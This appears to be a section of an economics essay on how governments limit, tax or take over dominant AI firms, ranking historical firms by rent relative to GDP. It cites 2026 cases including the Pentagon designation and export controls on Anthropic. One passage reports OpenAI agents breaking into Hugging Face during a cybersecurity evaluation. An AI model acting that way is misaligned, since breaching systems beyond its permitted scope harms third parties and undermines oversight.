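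Evidence from oil states is less clear. If resource income reduced governments' need for consent, countries should become less democratic as their oil income grows. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over up to two centuries and found no such pattern. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reexamined the same data and found that oil has hindered democracy since about 1980, after governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, so established institutions can survive a large change in the state's sources of income.

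But Norway still needs Norwegian workers, police and soldiers, and retired Americans rely on working people to run elections and pay out pensions. No country has yet tried to sustain a democracy when the government could do without nearly everyone's work. The case that citizens would keep their influence is strong while AI replaces only office workers, but much weaker if it also replaces the people who would have to carry out an illegal order. A parliament could require early on that people continue to command the police and army and count the votes, even after machines could do those jobs more cheaply.

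## What resistance follows at each scale

Resistance is what governments and publics do to limit, tax, split or take over a firm. So far, its speed has depended more on the instrument than on the size of the firm. In June 2026 the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers, then withdrew the order 18 days later. The government's antitrust case against Google's search business began in October 2020 and is still on appeal.

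| Instrument | What the government needs | Recent use |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement ban | A finding that the product is a security risk | Pentagon against Anthropic, March 2026 |
| Export control | An order from the executive branch | Two Anthropic models, June 2026 |
| Antitrust | Proof of a monopoly and of unlawful conduct | Google and Meta, since 2020 |
| Lawsuit over harm | Evidence of damage and of carelessness | California against OpenAI, November 2026 |
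| Limits on data centres | A local vote or planning decision | 40 local measures, November 2026 |
| Tax on rent | A law, and profits that the tax office can find | European levy on energy profits, 2022 |
| Public stake | Money, or something else to trade for shares | US government and Intel, 2025 |
| Nationalisation | A law and compensation | No AI firm so far |

### Bans and export controls

Anthropic's contracts barred the Defense Department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Claude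 a supply chain risk under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Three days later the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Federal courts have since disagreed about the government's designations of Anthropic. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled against a parallel designation under a different rule. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that she found the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the 2018 law. The majority accepted the department's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government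 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. But this affects only one large customer, and Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation.

The export control order of 12 June affected all customers, though it barred only foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Some of Anthropic's own employees were foreign nationals, and the company said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). A senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable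 5 (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department reviewed the security concerns and lifted the controls on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

A few days earlier, the government had been choosing which companies could use Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had agreed to let the government screen users of a new OpenAI model (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). OpenAI's agreement suggests that an export ban can also influence firms it does not cover.

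China moved just as quickly against a much larger company. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled, was about to raise more than $34 billion, which would have been the largest share sale in history. The Shanghai exchange suspended the sale ten days after the speech, two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for making merchants sell only on its platform. Regulators also forced Ant to reorganise under stricter financial supervision, and Ma gave up control of it in 2023.

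Alibaba's profit was about 0.15% of Chinese GDP, and the fine took only an eighth of one year's profit. The company's market value fell by more than three-quarters over two years, partly because investors feared what the government would do next and partly because Alibaba was losing customers to rivals. The government later needed private investment to revive a weak economy, and in 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with business leaders.

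### Antitrust since 2020

US agencies have won rulings that Google broke the law, but they have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

In 2025 a judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and on 2 September 2026 another judge, Leonie Brinkema, refused to make it sell part of its advertising technology. She called a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that Google had argued that its advertising exchange handles 55 million requests a second and has to keep working.

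The judge instead ordered Google to connect its advertising tools to rival products, share data with competitors and stop favouring itself in auctions. The Department of Justice (2026) calls this substantial relief. Vaheesan (2026), whose employer filed briefs supporting the government, argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that the order leaves Google able to restrict competition. During the case, the department had warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways that would be hard to detect. Manipulation would be harder still to detect in an AI model, because even its developers cannot fully explain its behaviour.

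Between the decision on Chrome and September 2026, Alphabet's market value rose by $1.3 trillion, about 4% of US GDP. Enthusiasm about AI explains much of the gain, but investors plainly did not expect the court orders to do much harm.

An appeals court could hear arguments in the search case as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The government wants the court to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026).

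In November 2025, Meta defeated the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) claim that it had kept a monopoly in social networking by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. The judge found that Meta had no monopoly because it competes with YouTube and TikTok, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). The FTC replies that Meta bought its most serious competitors and has stayed dominant for more than a decade. In October 2026 it urged the appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

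The FTC sued Meta in 2020, and by the time the court ruled, TikTok was one of Meta's main competitors. A delay like that would help an AI firm even more, because the leading model changes every few months. The firm's market share could fall from 70% to 30% between the lawsuit and the ruling.

An AI firm of today's size would probably defeat a monopolization suit just by showing that it isn't a monopoly. In the 1945 Alcoa case, the judge wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% certainly was not enough. Anthropic has about 34% of worldwide AI spending. The government could try to define a narrower market, such as coding agents for large companies, but Anthropic would then point to how easily programmers switch.

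### Lawsuits over harm, and votes against data centres

A state can sue a firm for causing harm without proving that the firm has a monopoly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

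Lawsuits can take a lot of money from an industry. In 1998 the largest American cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, or roughly 0.09% of 1998 GDP each year. They were able to pass much of the cost on to smokers because the main competitors were all paying. OpenAI would find it harder to pass on the cost of a judgment against it alone, since its customers could move to Anthropic or Google.

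Local limits on data centres need only a majority of voters in one place. The November 2026 ballot measures were spread across ten states, and 40 of them went against the industry, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). A company can often build elsewhere, so these votes mostly affect where data centres go unless many places act together.

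If the limits held back the whole industry, they could raise AI rents. Suppose they left customers with 10% less compute than they would otherwise have used. At the demand elasticity of 1.1 that Demirer and colleagues estimate, prices would rise by about 10%, so AI firms would serve 10% fewer requests but lose only 1% of their revenue. The owners of existing data centres would collect most of the extra rent. Anthropic, which has reserved capacity years ahead, would gain an advantage over a newcomer that had reserved none.

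### Taxing the rent

A tax on pure rent would not discourage useful activity, but a government has to find the rent before it can tax it. *When Extractive Profits End up in Tax Havens* (Chiocchetti, Moreau-Kastler and colleagues, 2026) finds that oil and mining companies book $12 of every $100 of profit in low-tax countries, and $20 of each additional $100 when commodity prices jump. These companies should be among the easiest to tax, because a well or a mine cannot move to another country.

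The estimate comes from reports that 77 multinationals filed on their profits in 206 countries. A rise in the copper price increases the profits of copper miners but not of gas producers, so Chiocchetti and colleagues could trace the extra profits to the subsidiaries that reported them. Subsidiaries in tax havens paid 6% tax, compared with 33% in the countries where the companies extract. If the $20 would otherwise have appeared in an extracting country, moving it to a haven saves the company about $5.40 in tax.

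In 2022 the European Union told its members to tax fossil fuel companies' excess profits at 33% or more. France expected its version to raise about €200 million and collected €69 million. Spain taxed revenue instead of profit and collected about €1.1 billion. Revenue is harder to move abroad because it depends on where the customers are.

But a tax on revenue can fall on a firm that earns no rent. A 3% tax on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been about $0.5 billion, though it made an operating loss that quarter. The same tax would take a tenth of the rent of Amodei's hypothetical firm, which earns $900 billion of rent on $3 trillion of revenue.

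Chiocchetti and colleagues propose two other tax bases. A government could tax a share of a company's worldwide profit based on the proportion of its sales made in that country, so moving profit between subsidiaries would not lower the tax. Or it could tax increases in a company's market value, which are easy to observe. But market value includes expected rent that may never arrive. Nvidia's value rose by $1.46 trillion between the end of March and mid-May 2026. A 10% tax on that gain would have cost Nvidia $146 billion, more than its profit in the previous financial year, and by December most of the gain had disappeared.

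*The Global Allocation of Extractive Windfalls* (Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler, 2025) estimates that governments of producing countries receive about 41 cents of each extra dollar that higher prices bring, even with profit shifting. Part of this comes from royalties, which a company owes on what it extracts. Many governments also own their producers, and state companies supply about 55% of the world's oil and gas.

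An AI firm's most valuable asset is a file, which isn't tied to one place as an oil well is. The firm could license its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have the subsidiary collect customers' payments. Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler cite estimates that multinationals in general book around 36% of their foreign profits in tax havens. A tax on AI rents would therefore probably lose more revenue to profit shifting than the oil levies did, unless it were based on worldwide profit or sales.

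### The Windfall Clause

A government or the public could also obtain a promise from AI firms before the rent exists. *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford, proposed that AI firms commit to giving away part of any profits above a set share of world output. A firm that thinks such profits are unlikely gives up little by signing and gains goodwill immediately.

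The amount a firm would pay depends on the brackets. Suppose it promised 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world GDP, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. World GDP is about $120 trillion, so payments would start once profits passed about $120 billion, which is what Nvidia earned in its last financial year.

| Firm | Rent a year | Payment under these brackets | Part of rent |
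|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion firm | $40 billion | None | 0% |
| Amodei's firm | $900 billion | $8 billion | 0.9% |
| Half of US work, high price | $3.8 trillion | $531 billion | 14% |

The table treats rent as the firm's whole profit, so actual payments would be slightly higher than it shows. Amodei's firm would have a profit share about six times the largest of any of the eight American giants, yet it would owe less than 1% of its rent. A clause with these brackets would matter only in the most extreme cases.

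A promise to share rents also has to last until the firm earns them. When OpenAI first took outside investors in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned everything above the caps to its nonprofit parent. It removed the caps when it reorganised in October 2025, before it had any profits to share, and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company instead. The new arrangement will probably give the nonprofit more if OpenAI does moderately well, and less if it earns enormous rents. A contract with a government, or a condition on a permit or subsidy, would be harder to change than a commitment the firm makes only to itself.

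### What it would take to fund a basic income

Nayebi estimates how productive AI would have to become before the income it generates could pay every American adult $12,000 a year, which would cost 11% of GDP. The calculation starts with three quantities: the transfer as a share of GDP (*b*), the part of AI income that the government collects (Θ), and the part that goes on running costs (*c*). Other things equal, AI's productivity on the tasks it automates has to reach a threshold that is proportional to

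(*b*/(Θ(1 − *c*)))^0.66

The exponent reflects how hard it is to substitute one kind of work for another. Nayebi assumes that machines can do 42% of tasks, that 60% of AI income goes to costs and that no new kinds of work appear. Nayebi's measure of AI income includes the normal return on capital as well as rent, and it covers the whole economy, not one firm.

| Part of AI income the government collects | AI productivity needed, relative to today's automation | AI income needed, relative to GDP |
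|---|---|---|
| 14.5% (US today) | 5.6 times | 190% |
| 33% | 3.2 times | 83% |
| 100% (full public ownership) | 1.6 times | 28% |

Nayebi concludes that most of the gain comes from raising the government's share to a third and that nationalisation adds comparatively little. The last column, which follows from the same assumptions, makes this hard to accept. At today's rate, the government would collect 14.5% of the 40 cents left from each dollar after costs, or 5.8 cents. Funding the transfer of 11% of GDP would then require AI income of 190% of GDP, which is impossible however far AI progresses. Even if the government took a third, AI income would have to be five-sixths of GDP.

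The assumption about costs is too pessimistic because much of the 60% goes to chip makers and cloud companies, which the government can also tax. Without that deduction, collecting a third would require AI income of 33% of GDP, still far more than any single firm receives in the earlier estimates. A third of the rent of Amodei's firm would pay each American adult about $1,100 a year.

In Nayebi's model, breaking up an AI firm can also make a transfer harder to fund. The government can tax a monopolist's large profit in one place, but if a court splits the firm and prices fall, customers keep that money and the government has to tax them to collect it. Reducing the transfer to 5% of GDP lowers the threshold for funding it from 5.6 to 3.3 times today's productivity.

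### Public stakes and nationalisation

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by paying with grants it had already promised. Two months earlier it got a "golden share" in US Steel, with a veto over some decisions, as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy it. In 2023 a Chinese state fund took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. Governments can therefore get a say in a company cheaply when the company wants a grant or a permit from them.

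Buying a stake at the market price does not by itself give the public any of the rent investors already expect. Anthropic's value of about $1.1 trillion in late November consisted mostly of expected rent. If the government had bought the whole company at that price, it would have paid for that rent in advance and come out ahead only if Anthropic did better than investors expected. To collect rent that investors already expect, it would have to buy early, pay below the market price or get the shares in return for something the firm needs. Public holdings can pay for services over time, as in Singapore, where the government can spend up to half of the expected long-run return on the reserves its investment funds manage, as Nayebi describes.

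A public stake would also change the government's incentives. A government with 10% of Amodei's firm would own shares worth $3 trillion and might hesitate to sue, tax or regulate the company.

Full nationalisation in the United States needs a law. In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authorisation from Congress. The owners would also have a right to compensation. When the government took over the railroads in the First World War, it paid their owners roughly their average earnings over the previous three years, so it gained control but little of the rent.

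An AI firm could be harder to nationalize than Aramco, whose oil stayed in the ground when its ownership changed. Many of the firm's researchers could resign on the first day, and much of its compute belongs to other companies. A government could keep the models, but it would lose the lead within months if nobody was left to improve them.

### A ladder by size

The next table groups the historical cases by rent relative to GDP, using profit or dividends where rent can't be calculated. Some firms therefore belong lower than the table puts them.

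| Rent / GDP | Historical cases | Usual leverage | Usual response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | The eight American giants, the East India Company as a trader, Alibaba, Anthropic now | Access to officials, influence on obscure rules | Lawsuits, price rules, occasionally a breakup | Days for orders, decades for breakups |
| 0.5–2% | The Dutch East India Company, the English one as a ruler in the 1820s, Samsung | Friendly politicians, pardons, renewed charters | Punishment that is later softened, conditions on privileges | Years to decades |
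| 2–10% | Nokia, United Fruit in Guatemala | Laws the firm wants, or help from a foreign government | Accommodation at home, seizure from foreigners | None, or about half a century |
| Above 10% | Aramco, counting what it pays the state | The state's budget depends on the firm | State ownership | 17 years to half the profits, 47 to full ownership |

Anthropic today and the $200 billion firm are at the lowest level. A government can do without either, which is why the Pentagon could ban Claude within a week of Anthropic's refusal. At the second quarter's pace, 18 days of Anthropic's revenue came to $2.3 billion, less than 0.01% of GDP, and the export controls covered only two of its models.

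The same order against Amodei's firm, on the 2–10% rung, would do much more economic damage. If its American customers spent $650 billion a year to replace work that used to cost five times as much, switching off the models for 18 days would stop about $160 billion of work, or 0.5% of a year's GDP, unless the customers had another supplier ready. The fast instruments therefore do the least damage when used against small firms, and they remain usable against a large firm only if it has good competitors.

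The firm that does half of American work at a low price, with rent of 1.5% of GDP, would be on the second rung. Its profit would be more than three times the largest share of GDP that any American firm has ever earned, so Congress would certainly pay attention. Samsung's history suggests that prosecutors might convict the firm's leaders and politicians might then pardon them for the sake of the economy. The United States depends less on exports than South Korea does, so American politicians might be less willing to pardon them.

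The only case of rent above 10% of GDP is a state oil company. The firm with a near-monopoly over American work, with rent of 11.5% of GDP, would collect more than half as much as the federal government does in taxes. Either the government would take a large part of that rent or the firm would have a large role in running the government. No private firm in a rich democracy has been large enough to show which would happen.

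A firm's growth rate affects the resistance it faces at every scale. If Anthropic's revenue tripled each year, it would reach Amodei's $3 trillion in about half the time that the Google search case has already lasted. If it grew 30% a year, courts and legislatures would have time to act. Courts can therefore resist a firm much more reliably if it grows like an ordinary technology company.

### Why the ladder is a weak guide

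The table contains only 15 or so firms, nearly all of them famous, and only three are on the two upper rungs. The two cases on the 2–10% rung also had opposite outcomes, as Finland accommodated Nokia and Guatemala took land from United Fruit. The cases still show that size alone does not determine the response.

A firm's foreign ownership often provokes more resistance than its size. Since 2020, no US court has forced an American technology giant to sell a major business, but in 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American operations or see it banned. In January 2026 a group led by American investors took over those operations, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. A leading AI firm could therefore be safe at home but face seizure, bans or special taxes abroad. Most of the revenue in Amodei's estimate comes from abroad, so foreign governments could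 remove a large part of the rent even if the firm's own government did nothing.

Military value has sometimes protected firms from government action and sometimes provoked it. The Pentagon's support helped AT&T keep its equipment maker in 1956 but did not prevent the breakup of 1984. The Pentagon found Anthropic's models useful enough to want them without restrictions, and it punished the company for refusing. A firm whose capability no rival could match would be harder to ban, because the military would be worse off without it, but the government would also have a stronger reason to take control of it.

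Rivalry between countries usually helps a country's leading firm. An American president who wanted to split the leading AI firm would hear that doing so would benefit China, and this argument would be strongest if the firm's lead came from having its research and compute in one place. But Beijing faced the same rivalry in 2020 and still weakened two of its most successful technology companies, because it cared more about keeping them under political control.
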